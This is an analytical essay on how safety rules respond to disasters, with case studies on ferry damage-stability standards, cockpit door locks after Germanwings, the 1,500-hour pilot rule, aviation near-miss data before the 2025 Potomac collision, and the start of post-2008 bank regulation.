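The al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sailed outside the area the agreement covered. On the night of 2 February 2006 it was crossing the Red Sea from Duba in Saudi Arabia to Safaga in Egypt when a fire broke out on its car deck. The crew fought the fire with seawater for hours. The water did not drain, and it collected on the deck until the ship capsized early the next morning. About 1,000 of the 1,400 or so people on board died.

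The doors had stayed shut and the hull was intact, so the rules on doors and collisions did not address this kind of flooding. The water came from fixed sprinklers required by the fire rules, and the stability rules had not taken account of it. Suppose the sprinklers deliver five litres a minute to each square metre of a section of deck 40 metres long and 20 metres wide. That is four tonnes a minute, or 240 tonnes an hour. If the drains block, the imaginary ferry has ten centimetres of water on its deck after one hour and half a metre after five.

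A ship built to the Stockholm standard would have had more time, but no practical amount of stability is enough if the pumps keep adding water that cannot drain. The remedy is drainage that debris cannot easily block, and in 2009 IMO issued guidelines on draining firefighting water from vehicle decks. The danger was foreseeable, since anybody who had studied the Herald knew that water on an open deck can capsize a ship.

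### From fixed cases to probabilities

SOLAS 90 and the Stockholm Agreement are deterministic, meaning they list particular kinds of damage a ship must survive. A ship can satisfy every listed case and still sink when a collision makes a slightly different hole. The alternative is to weight every kind of hole by how likely it is. IMO had already applied this approach to cargo ships, using data on past collisions, and extended it to passenger ships in the SOLAS 2009 amendments, adopted in December 2006.

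The designer works out the probability that a collision will flood each possible group of compartments, and the probability that the ship survives in each case. The designer then multiplies the two probabilities for each group and adds up the results to get the attained index, A. The ship passes if A is at least equal to the required index, R, which rises with the number of people on board. For example, suppose 60% of collisions flood one compartment and the ship always survives them, 30% flood two and it survives 70% of the time, and 10% flood three and it always sinks. Then A is 0.6 + 0.21 + 0, or 0.81.

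This corrects overfitting in the statistical sense, because the rule is fitted to the whole range of collisions rather than to one. It is also close to a goal-based rule, since the designer can arrange the walls in any way that reaches the required index. Its weakness is that good results in common collisions can make up for hopeless ones in rare collisions. The ship in the example passes any requirement up to 0.81, even though one collision in ten would certainly sink it.

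The European Maritime Safety Agency, an EU body, paid for two studies of what this meant for ferries. The first, in 2009, found that SOLAS 2009 made it possible to design ships "with significant deficits with regard to safety." For the second, *Study of the specific damage stability parameters of Ro-Ro passenger vessels*, Jasionowski (2011) worked with shipbuilders and laboratories on five designs that complied with the new rules. The team followed Formal Safety Assessment, IMO's procedure for comparing risks and costs before writing a rule, and tested scale models in a tank in Vienna.

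The designs typically had no stability left in 10% of the feasible flooding cases and would capsize quickly even in calm water. In about another 20%, they had some stability, but not enough to withstand waves of up to four metres, and could capsize within half an hour. Models capsized in 134 of 385 tests, but this is not an estimate of how often real ferries would capsize after a collision, because the purpose of such tests is to find the wave height at which a damaged ship is lost.

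Jasionowski estimated that the world fleet of 1,499 ferries had one to three real flooding accidents a year. If 10% of those led to a rapid capsize, there would be one such capsize every three to ten years. The study proposed a target of no more than one large accident in 100 years, and a much higher required index to achieve it.

Jasionowski judged that the older Stockholm Agreement was also insufficient to prevent a flooding accident with major loss of life, and criticised it for "focusing on a small sample of flooding cases." The same criticism applies to any overfitted rule. SOLAS 2009 did not have that fault, but it was unsafe because IMO had set the pass mark too low, so a ship could comply while failing too many of the flooding cases the rule considered.

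### Directive 2023/946 and its threshold

In June 2017 the IMO raised the required index in a version of SOLAS known as SOLAS 2020. The EU then had to decide whether ferries in its waters still needed the Stockholm rules. *Directive (EU) 2023/946* (2023) requires new ferries certified for more than 1,350 people to meet SOLAS 2020, which an assessment found would make them significantly safer than the older European rules had. For ferries certified for 1,350 people or fewer, the company may choose between the Stockholm rules and a stricter version of SOLAS 2020.

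The EU's stricter version matters because SOLAS 2020 sets a lower standard for small ships. For a ferry with 500 people on board, SOLAS 2020 requires an index of about 0.74 and the EU's version requires 0.79. At 1,350 people, both require 0.85. Jasionowski urged regulators to take the remainder, one minus the index, seriously as the probability of losing the ship. On that reading, a ferry with 1,350 people that only just passes would be lost in about 15% of the collisions that flood it, and one with 500 people that only just meets the EU's version would be lost in about 21%.

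The EU kept the Stockholm option because some designs for smaller ferries would have had difficulty meeting the higher index. That was a concession to shipowners, but it also counts in favour of the Stockholm Agreement. Almost three decades after the Estonia sank, the EU still accepted the rule written in response, and did not think the new international standard was enough on its own for smaller ferries.

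Grandfathering has also survived. Ferries in regular service at an EU port by 5 December 2024 may continue under the earlier rules. An older ferry that joins an EU route after that date, and has never held a certificate under the European rules, must meet one of the listed standards. In July 2026 the Commission proposed combining the directive and its amendments in a single text without changing their substance. By 5 June 2033 the Commission must evaluate how the directive has worked, including how many owners of smaller ferries have chosen the Stockholm rules.

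## 2001 to 2017: Locked cockpit doors and minimum pilot hours

After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people, airlines had less than two years to fit stronger cockpit doors to their existing aircraft, whereas owners of older ferries could put off new safety rules for years. The new doors kept intruders out, but on two flights a pilot locked his colleague out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft. In the two crashes, 183 people died.

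In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and the plane crashed, killing 50 people. The U.S. Congress responded by requiring most new airline pilots to have flown at least 1,500 hours, although both Colgan pilots had flown more than 2,000.

### How the door locks

Most airlines chose a door with an electric lock and a keypad on the cabin side. The *Final Report* (2016) on the Germanwings crash by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the Airbus A320's version. To enter, a crew member types a code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots look at a camera picture of the entrance and hold a switch at UNLOCK to open the door. If nobody touches the switch, the door stays locked.

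An emergency code lets the crew into the cockpit if the pilots have passed out. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. Since a hijacker might force a flight attendant to enter the code, the pilots can override it by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. They can repeat this as often as they like, so the code doesn't help if the pilot inside refuses to open the door.

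Regulators assumed that the danger came from outside the cockpit. An American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the risk of another intruder. BEA reports that regulators later refined the rules to allow for sudden loss of cabin pressure, unconscious pilots and broken locks, but never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

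They had some reason to consider it. BEA lists flights on which a crew member's mental illness or deliberate act caused or may have caused trouble. Four of them were airliner crashes between 1982 and 1999 that killed 389 people, though two remain partly unexplained. But these crashes gave them no reason to think that a lock would make much difference. In two of them, the co-pilot was in the cockpit and could not overcome the captain. On EgyptAir flight 990, in 1999, the captain got back to the controls and still failed to save the aircraft.

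### LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525

On 29 November 2013 a LAM Mozambique Airlines jet was flying from Maputo to Luanda at 38,000 feet when the co-pilot went to the lavatory. The captain reset the autopilot's target altitude three times, finally to 592 feet, far below ground level there. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the cockpit recorder picked up someone pounding on the door. The aircraft crashed in a Namibian national park and all 33 people on board died.

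Germanwings flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015 and crashed, killing all 150 people on board. Less than half a minute after the cockpit door closed behind the captain, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude it accepts. The descent took ten minutes. Nearly four minutes into it, the buzzer sounded once, for one second, as it does for an ordinary request to enter the cockpit. The co-pilot may have moved the door switch to LOCK, which would have disabled the keypad. The recorder then picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking someone to open the door and, in the last two minutes, violent blows.

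Two weeks earlier, a doctor had diagnosed the co-pilot with a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. The co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly, and he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. BEA's eleven recommendations covered matters such as psychiatric checks, pilots' loss of income and medical confidentiality.

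None of them proposed a change to the door. BEA considered a fingerprint reader, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door back to put the lavatory on the secure side. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost for little security benefit, and that hijackers were still the greater threat. The objection to the first two is strong, because a hijacker could seize the pilot outside and use the finger or the key. Moving the door would have protected against both dangers, since neither pilot would have to leave the secure area, but it would have removed a passenger lavatory.

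That same month, by contrast, Namibia's investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to study threats from "both sides of the cockpit door", according to *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013*, a summary of their findings. They also wanted standards to prevent anyone from locking out authorised crew.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can let the pilot back in, and BEA thought that having another person there might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. BEA warned that the procedure could not prevent every suicide, because captains had deliberately crashed aircraft with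 a co-pilot beside them.

LAM already had this procedure. African Aerospace reports that the Namibian investigators praised the airline's safety procedures for being well above the international minimum, but the crew apparently did not follow this one.

Many European pilots disliked the recommendation. In February 2016 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, complained in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measures taken after the crash did not rest on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. In a survey EASA was running at the time, the most common objection was that the procedure harmed security. Other respondents mentioned distraction and the extra work for cabin crew. EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) reports that, of 268 answers EASA chose to balance the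 different groups, 165 called its measures ineffective or inappropriate and 81 approved of them. EASA cautioned that the answers might not represent the industry.

In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide, after assessing the risks for itself, whether to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. OPSGROUP (2016), a network for people who run international flights, pointed out that many cockpits have only a folding spare seat, and that the pilot may be back by the time the attendant has unfolded it. In 2017 Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, and other German airlines dropped the two-person procedure.

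EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. It cites experience in countries that require the procedure, including the United States, China and Japan, where the added risks have not outweighed the benefit. But its main reason is pilot illness rather than suicide. In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control. Airlines and regulators had judged the procedure by how well it would prevent another Germanwings crash, and so gave too little weight to the risk of a lone pilot falling ill.

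The recommendation is still not binding. An airline can do without a second person if it shows its national authority that another arrangement is equally safe, and the recommendation does not cover aircraft without a spare cockpit seat.

### The second barrier

Pilots still have to open a locked cockpit door for meals and lavatory breaks. In 2018 the US Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a second barrier that would slow an attacker while the door was open. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) sets out the rule and estimates that each barrier will cost $35,000 to buy and install. The rule covers only newly built passenger aircraft, while the original door rule also covered existing ones.

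The FAA set the deadline for August 2025, then moved it back a year because airlines said they needed more time to train crews, FlightGlobal reported. JetBlue asked for another year after Airbus said it would not have a certified barrier ready for the A220 in time, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*.

The barrier guards against the same danger as the door. BEA examined a similar arrangement at one airline, where a flight attendant closes a panel across the aisle before a pilot leaves the cockpit. A barrier like this would not have saved the Germanwings flight, because the pilot who stayed inside could still have locked the door.

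### Deaths caused and hijackings prevented

Nobody can count the hijackings that the doors prevented. *Flight Deck Security*, an aviation safety article, calls them "extremely successful" at preventing a repeat of the 2001 attacks. No such attack has happened since, but airport screening also improved, and passengers who know what hijackers may intend are more likely to fight back. The doors have also kept out at least one disturbed pilot. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight began to talk incoherently and walked out of the cockpit. The co-pilot brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the original captain when he tried to get back in. The aircraft landed safely in Texas.

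The 2001 hijackings killed an average of about 750 people per aircraft. If the doors have stopped even one attack of that size, they have saved about four times as many people as died in the two crashes. They were therefore probably worth fitting. But regulators could also have required a second person in the cockpit from the beginning, at little cost and without weakening the door. Airlines in many countries already did this before 2015.

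EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2025 study by outside contractors, rates the doors' effect on safety as "high negative" but describes them as necessary. The European rules that followed the Germanwings crash required psychological assessments, support programmes, and drug and alcohol tests. The study treats these measures as only a partial answer, because a pilot can still lock everyone else out. The door can also jam and keep a pilot out, as happened on an Air India flight in 2013.

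### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, slowed down too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The Q400 has a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and a stick pusher, which pushes the nose down if the aircraft gets closer to one. The captain pulled back on the controls instead of lowering the nose. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

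The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named the captain's response as the probable cause. Tom Haueter, its head of aviation safety, said he had never seen a pilot react to a stall that way, FlightGlobal reported. But the NTSB also found that although airline pilots practised responding to the first signs of a stall, their training did not prepare them for an unexpected one or teach them to recover from a full stall. Pilots in other accidents had also responded wrongly to the stick pusher.

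AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reports that the captain had failed four FAA tests for pilot's certificates, three of them before Colgan hired him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* adds that the airline had no formal programme for weak pilots. The captain had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer (the co-pilot) 2,244, though the newspaper describes her as relatively inexperienced. The safety issues listed in NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) include fatigue, stall training, remedial training and pilots' records, but not minimum flight hours.

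Congress dealt with most of these issues in the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. The Act called for training in stall recovery, remedial training for weak pilots, a database of pilots' records and new limits on working hours, and it encouraged airlines to collect safety data from routine flights. It also required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours, whereas previously they could start with 250. The FAA's 2013 rule allows fewer hours for some pilots, such as 750 for military-trained pilots and 1,000 for graduates of certain university aviation courses.

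Research gives the 1,500-hour figure little support. In 2010, the Pilot Source Study, run by researchers at American universities that train pilots, examined 2,156 pilots recently hired by regional airlines. Those who had flown 500 to 1,000 hours before joining did best in airline training. A later round found that pilots hired under the new rule needed more extra training than those hired before it. The universities had an interest in showing that their graduates needed fewer hours, and success in training is not the same as safety in service. Airlines may also have had a smaller pool to choose from under the new rule. Still, if the extra hours had a large benefit, it should have appeared somewhere in these results.

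The victims' families and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, have defended the rule against every attempt to loosen it. Their best argument is that the captain had flown only a little over 600 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005. Under the new rule he would have needed about 900 more before he could fly its passengers, and in that time he might have improved or given up. They also point out that no American airline had another crash on this scale until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

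The long gap cannot show which part of the law was responsible. European airlines hire co-pilots with far fewer hours and are also very safe. The whole course at Lufthansa's flying school averaged 240 flying hours, some of them in simulators. Hours alone also don't teach a pilot to recover from a stall. Less than four months after the Colgan crash, a co-pilot with almost 3,000 hours held the nose of Air France flight 447 up through a stall, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people.

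The hours requirement took effect in August 2013. Airlines had until March 2019, ten years after the crash, to begin training pilots to recover from a full stall.

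## 1958 to 2026: Aviation's move from accidents to data

Congress wrote the 1,500-hour rule after a single crash, but by then airlines and the FAA had spent more than 30 years learning to study flights that landed safely. Pilots report their mistakes confidentially, software searches flight recordings for signs of trouble, and analysts pool the results. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so studying them should make it easier to tell a real danger from a coincidental detail. But on 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, where radar had already recorded thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters.

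### Rules written in blood

Pilots often say that aviation's rules are written in blood, meaning that a rule appears only after people have died for lack of it. The FAA itself began that way. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not separate aircraft in that airspace, so the crews had to watch for other traffic themselves, a method known as see and avoid. In the spring of 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. That August Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the FAA and put it in charge of a single traffic control system for civil and military aircraft.

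The Act dealt with collisions in general, so it did not overfit, but it took 189 deaths to get it passed. Learning only from crashes also becomes harder as flying becomes safer, because there are fewer of them.

### Reports made in confidence

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The owners of the Herald and the Estonia also kept what they knew about near misses to themselves.

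Within weeks of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the scheme. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the 2025 collision, describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works. Anyone in aviation can send in a report. Experts read it, warn the authorities of anything urgent, combine reports of the same event, remove the names and add the result to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

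Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often a given problem happens. NASA also has to read them all, and Houston, McClure and Crowe, a team of investigative journalists, found that the number of reports was growing while staff remained limited. One co-pilot had reported passing within about 100 feet of a Navy jet on the way to San Diego.

In the late 1990s the FAA began approving similar schemes inside airlines, and it later added one for air traffic controllers. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, nobody can use it to discipline the person who sent it. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, gross negligence or deliberate falsehood.

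FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example of how this protection can help. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. They reported it themselves and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights, an outage that could have misled any other crew. Without the crew's account, investigators might have blamed the pilots for carelessness.

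Crews can report only what they notice, so airlines also copy data from flight recorders after ordinary flights and use software to pick out events such as landings that were too fast. If, for example, this happens on one landing in 5,000 at most airports but one in 500 on a particular runway, the airline can look for the reason before an aircraft runs off the end. The FAA began a trial of flight data analysis in 1995, and the analysis is still voluntary for American airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has required it for larger airliners since 2005. The recordings do not show why a crew landed too fast, so airlines use them alongside the crews' reports.

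### Ranking fixes by the deaths they would prevent

In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years, and the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, credits CAST's joint teams with much of the early progress. An analysis team studied past accidents of one type and listed the contributing factors, and an implementation team then worked out which remedies were practical. CAST estimated how much of the total risk of death each remedy would remove and compared that with its cost.

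Suppose flights into high ground cause 25% of expected deaths. A warning device would prevent 80% of these crashes, and 90% of aircraft will carry it. The device then removes 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%, of the total risk. A training course that addresses 40% of the risk but prevents only a tenth of those deaths removes 4%. If the device costs $900 million and the course $50 million, the course removes four times as much risk per dollar, so CAST would want to start with it, even though the device saves more lives in the end. (All these figures are invented.)

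This method makes overfitting less likely, because a shocking crash counts only for its share of expected deaths. But if the shares come from accident records, a mechanism that has never caused a crash gets a share of zero, however many near misses it has caused. CAST had seen this problem by 2003. Its diagram from that year, included in a briefing published by ICAO, shows analysts comparing incidents with a master list of contributing factors and developing new entries for anything missing.

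### Pooled data and safety management systems

A single airline may see a rare problem only once. In about 2008 the FAA began combining airlines' data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, removes anything that identifies an airline or crew. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants and could draw on radar data from over 120 million flights and recorder data from over 32 million.

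Analysts have already used ASIAS to identify one new hazard. The modern version of the terrain warning introduced after the 1974 crash sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were starting to distrust it. Analysts used the pooled data to find the causes, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. Investigators studying one crash at a time would probably have found the problem only after a crew had ignored a genuine warning.

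A safety management system is a company's procedure for finding its own hazards, judging how serious they are, acting on them and checking that the action worked. Annex 19, the ICAO standard on safety management, took effect in November 2013. The FAA gave scheduled American airlines until March 2018 to have a system in place, and all 70 met the deadline. The rule is goal-based because each airline designs its own system and must satisfy inspectors that it works. In an FAA example, an airliner's tail strikes the runway during take-off. The airline suspects that the passengers were badly distributed, maps every step of boarding and of the weight calculations to find where mistakes occur, and then has flight attendants count the passengers in each part of the cabin.

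### How much these programmes contributed

According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. In 2018 it reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, while almost nobody died on American airliners in 1998, so a comparison with 1998 makes sense only if the starting figure is an average over several years. But the improvement is too large to be explained by the choice of starting point.

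The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". It does not divide the credit among them, which would be hard because the causes overlap. CAST promoted terrain warnings, but the FAA also made them compulsory and manufacturers built them into new aircraft. A fair test would compare airlines in these programmes with airlines outside them that fly similar aircraft. But by 2018 the operators in ASIAS accounted for 99% of American airline flights, so few flights remained for comparison.

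ASIAS had barely started by 2008, and the deadline for safety management systems was 2018, so neither can have done much to produce the 83% fall. CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures by 2018, and only the latest 22 came from ASIAS data. Most of the early gains therefore probably came from studying many accidents together and ranking the remedies. CAST's next target was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, and the Washington collision happened in the last year of that period.

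### Whether airlines learn from near misses

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American airlines could keep improving now that they had so few accidents to learn from. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

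Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines took notice of a fire on board or ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before. They paid less attention to an aircraft rolling on a runway when it should have been stationary, because that had not yet led to an accident. If so, near misses give airlines more data but do little to uncover causes that past crashes haven't revealed, since airlines still use those crashes to decide which near misses matter. The researchers suggested looking again at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that had become common.

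Madsen also said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Near misses are hard to interpret because an aircraft that passes 500 feet from another may have escaped by luck, or its crew may have seen the other aircraft and passed it safely. After a hundred such events, staff can reasonably conclude that the system works.

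### The collision over the Potomac

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south at night when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The approach to runway 33 crosses a helicopter route that follows the east bank of the Potomac River. A helicopter on that bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach. An Army Black Hawk was flying the route on a check flight for one of its pilots.

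The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and the instructor on board replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the crew responsible for keeping clear. The NTSB concluded that he had not identified the jet. Poor radio reception had cut out the word "circling", which would have told him that the jet was changing runways. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board both.

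Flight 5342 carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which Congress had required after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. TCAS first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The jet's pilots received the warning about 20 seconds before the collision. They could not receive an instruction because TCAS suppresses those below 900 feet on descent, where they would often be false alarms. The pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

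The NTSB's main finding was that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and had failed to review it. The FAA had also ignored recommendations and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. More than 68 years after the Grand Canyon collision, this was still a primary means of keeping helicopters and airliners apart around Reagan National.

### Why thousands of close encounters led to no action

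Several systems held evidence of the danger before the collision.

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Nobody routinely counted them |
| Airline pilots' reports, 2020 to 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports | 0.5% of the total |
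| Controllers' mandatory reports, 2013 to 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports | 0.05% of the total |
| TCAS orders, 2020 to 2025 | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally | TCAS gives no orders close to the ground |
| FAA software that flags risky encounters, 2022 to 2025 | 874 encounters, none of which reviewers classed as a near collision | Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule |

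The FAA has a reasonable defence. The radar counts cover 944,179 flights, so the 85 closest encounters amount to about one in 11,000 flights. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.) The counts include encounters in which the helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and was legally keeping clear. The airport ranked 114th of 257 for TCAS orders, so an analyst looking for the country's most dangerous airport would have examined others first.

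That ranking was misleading because TCAS is designed not to give its stronger warnings at the height where the helicopter route crossed the approach. ASIAS analysts had found some risk near bridges farther from the airport but could not detect it closer in. TCAS does give milder traffic warnings at lower heights, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them. Although analysts had far more data than accidents could provide, the main measure relied on TCAS and did not cover the place where the collision happened.

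Many of the people who could have acted never saw the evidence. The airline, PSA, had a safety management system and took part in ASIAS, but had no access to the radar counts. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or analyse flight data from its helicopters, and its near-miss system contained no reports from the Washington area. Pilots of a helicopter without TCAS might never find out that they had set off an airliner's alarm. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures. Confidentiality encourages pilots to report but also restricts who can read the reports. Even the NTSB needs ASIAS's permission to publish anything from the pooled data.

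But some people had understood the danger without statistics. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress (Homendy, 2026). The group also asked to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because such markings were for aircraft on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could not produce records of any. A safety specialist told investigators that tower managers had discouraged reports that made the tower "look bad".

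In the weeks after the collision, the NTSB got the count of 15,214 encounters from ASIAS, so the FAA could have had it earlier if anyone there had asked. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts, roughly as the controllers had proposed more than a decade earlier. The FAA had treated near misses the same way Madsen and colleagues had found airlines treating them.

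### Whether the ROTOR Act overfits

Senators introduced the ROTOR Act in 2025 in response to the collision. The Senate and House then passed competing bills, and on 7 December 2026 committee leaders announced a compromise. Congress had not yet voted on it, but ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that the leaders expected to include it in a year-end legislative package.

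The bill's best-known provisions concern ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position by radio. Aircraft in busy airspace must already have ADS-B Out, which sends the broadcasts, but not ADS-B In, which receives them and shows pilots nearby traffic. The compromise requires ADS-B In by 2031, according to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). It also narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting. Routine and training flights would no longer qualify, according to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), a press release from the committee's Democrats.

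The NTSB found that the collision was not caused in part by one of its most widely reported facts, that the Black Hawk was not broadcasting that night. The controller was already tracking the helicopter by radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. On its own, the new limit on military exemptions would be a rule fitted to a coincidental detail. It makes sense combined with ADS-B In, because a receiver works best when every aircraft is transmitting, and the NTSB recommended changes to both.

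The case for ADS-B In rests on more than one accident. The NTSB had recommended it for some air tour flights after two sightseeing aircraft collided at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, and had pointed to its value in several other collisions. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate. In a simulation included in Homendy's testimony, ADS-B alerts would have given the jet's crew the helicopter's position 59 and 35 seconds before impact.

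That simulation replayed the accident, so it cannot show how many needless alerts the equipment would produce on other flights. TCAS already gave airliners near the airport more than 100 warnings a month about helicopters, counting only the aircraft that recorded them. Controllers also had frequent alerts, with their collision alarm audible during 18 radio transmissions in the half hour before the crash. If ADS-B In adds many alerts during landing, crews may learn to ignore them, as some did with terrain warnings. ASIAS could detect this if airlines record every alert.

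How the equipment delivers its warnings also matters. The helicopter crew had tablets that could display ADS-B traffic and would have alerted them to the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But pilots flying low at night with night-vision goggles were unlikely to look at a tablet strapped to a thigh, and its sound did not reach their helmets. The NTSB therefore recommended displays with alerts that crews can hear. In another simulation, a newer collision-avoidance system that could issue instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Before allowing this, regulators would have to check that instructions so close to the ground are safe.

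The rest of the bill is broader than the door rules that followed the Herald. It calls for reviews of helicopter routes across the country, a new office to coordinate the FAA and the military, and an expert panel to examine the FAA's safety management system. Route reviews would address the NTSB's main finding, and they do not depend on a pilot noticing an alert. However, the FAA was already required to review helicopter charts every year, and its air traffic control organisation already had a documented safety management system. Another review will help only if someone has the authority to move a route when controllers say it is dangerous.

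## 2008 to 2026: Bank rules after the financial crisis and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Like the FAA before the Potomac collision, the Federal Reserve had plenty of evidence of danger before Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Fed, the American central bank, supervised the bank and had 31 unresolved findings against it. Most of the Fed's rules for large banks dated from the 2008 financial crisis, when bad loans had brought banks down. Silicon Valley Bank had put most of its depositors' money into government-backed bonds, which the rules treated as nearly riskless, and the bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Critics said that regulators had been preparing for a repeat of the previous crisis. But a 2018 law and 2019 rules had also exempted the bank from much of what regulators wrote after that crisis.

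### What failed in 2008

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank with $100 of assets and $3 of capital can no longer repay everyone once its assets lose more than 3% of their value. Before 2008, some of the largest financial firms had about that little capital relative to their assets. They held loans to American home buyers, or securities built from those loans, that turned out to be worth much less than the firms had assumed.

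Many of these firms also borrowed from other financial firms for days or weeks at a time. When the lenders stopped renewing the loans, the borrowers had to sell assets in a falling market or fail, as the investment bank Lehman Brothers did in September 2008. Depositors also rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023, cites estimates that in 2008 Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits in 16 days and Wachovia lost about $10 billion in eight days.

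### What the new rules required

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The legal scholars Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about laws like it, because Romano distrusts legislation written in a crisis and Coffee doubts that reform happens without one. Also in 2010, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from many countries that agrees on common standards, published the Basel III rules. American regulators then wrote their own rules to implement both, with the strictest requirements for the largest banks.

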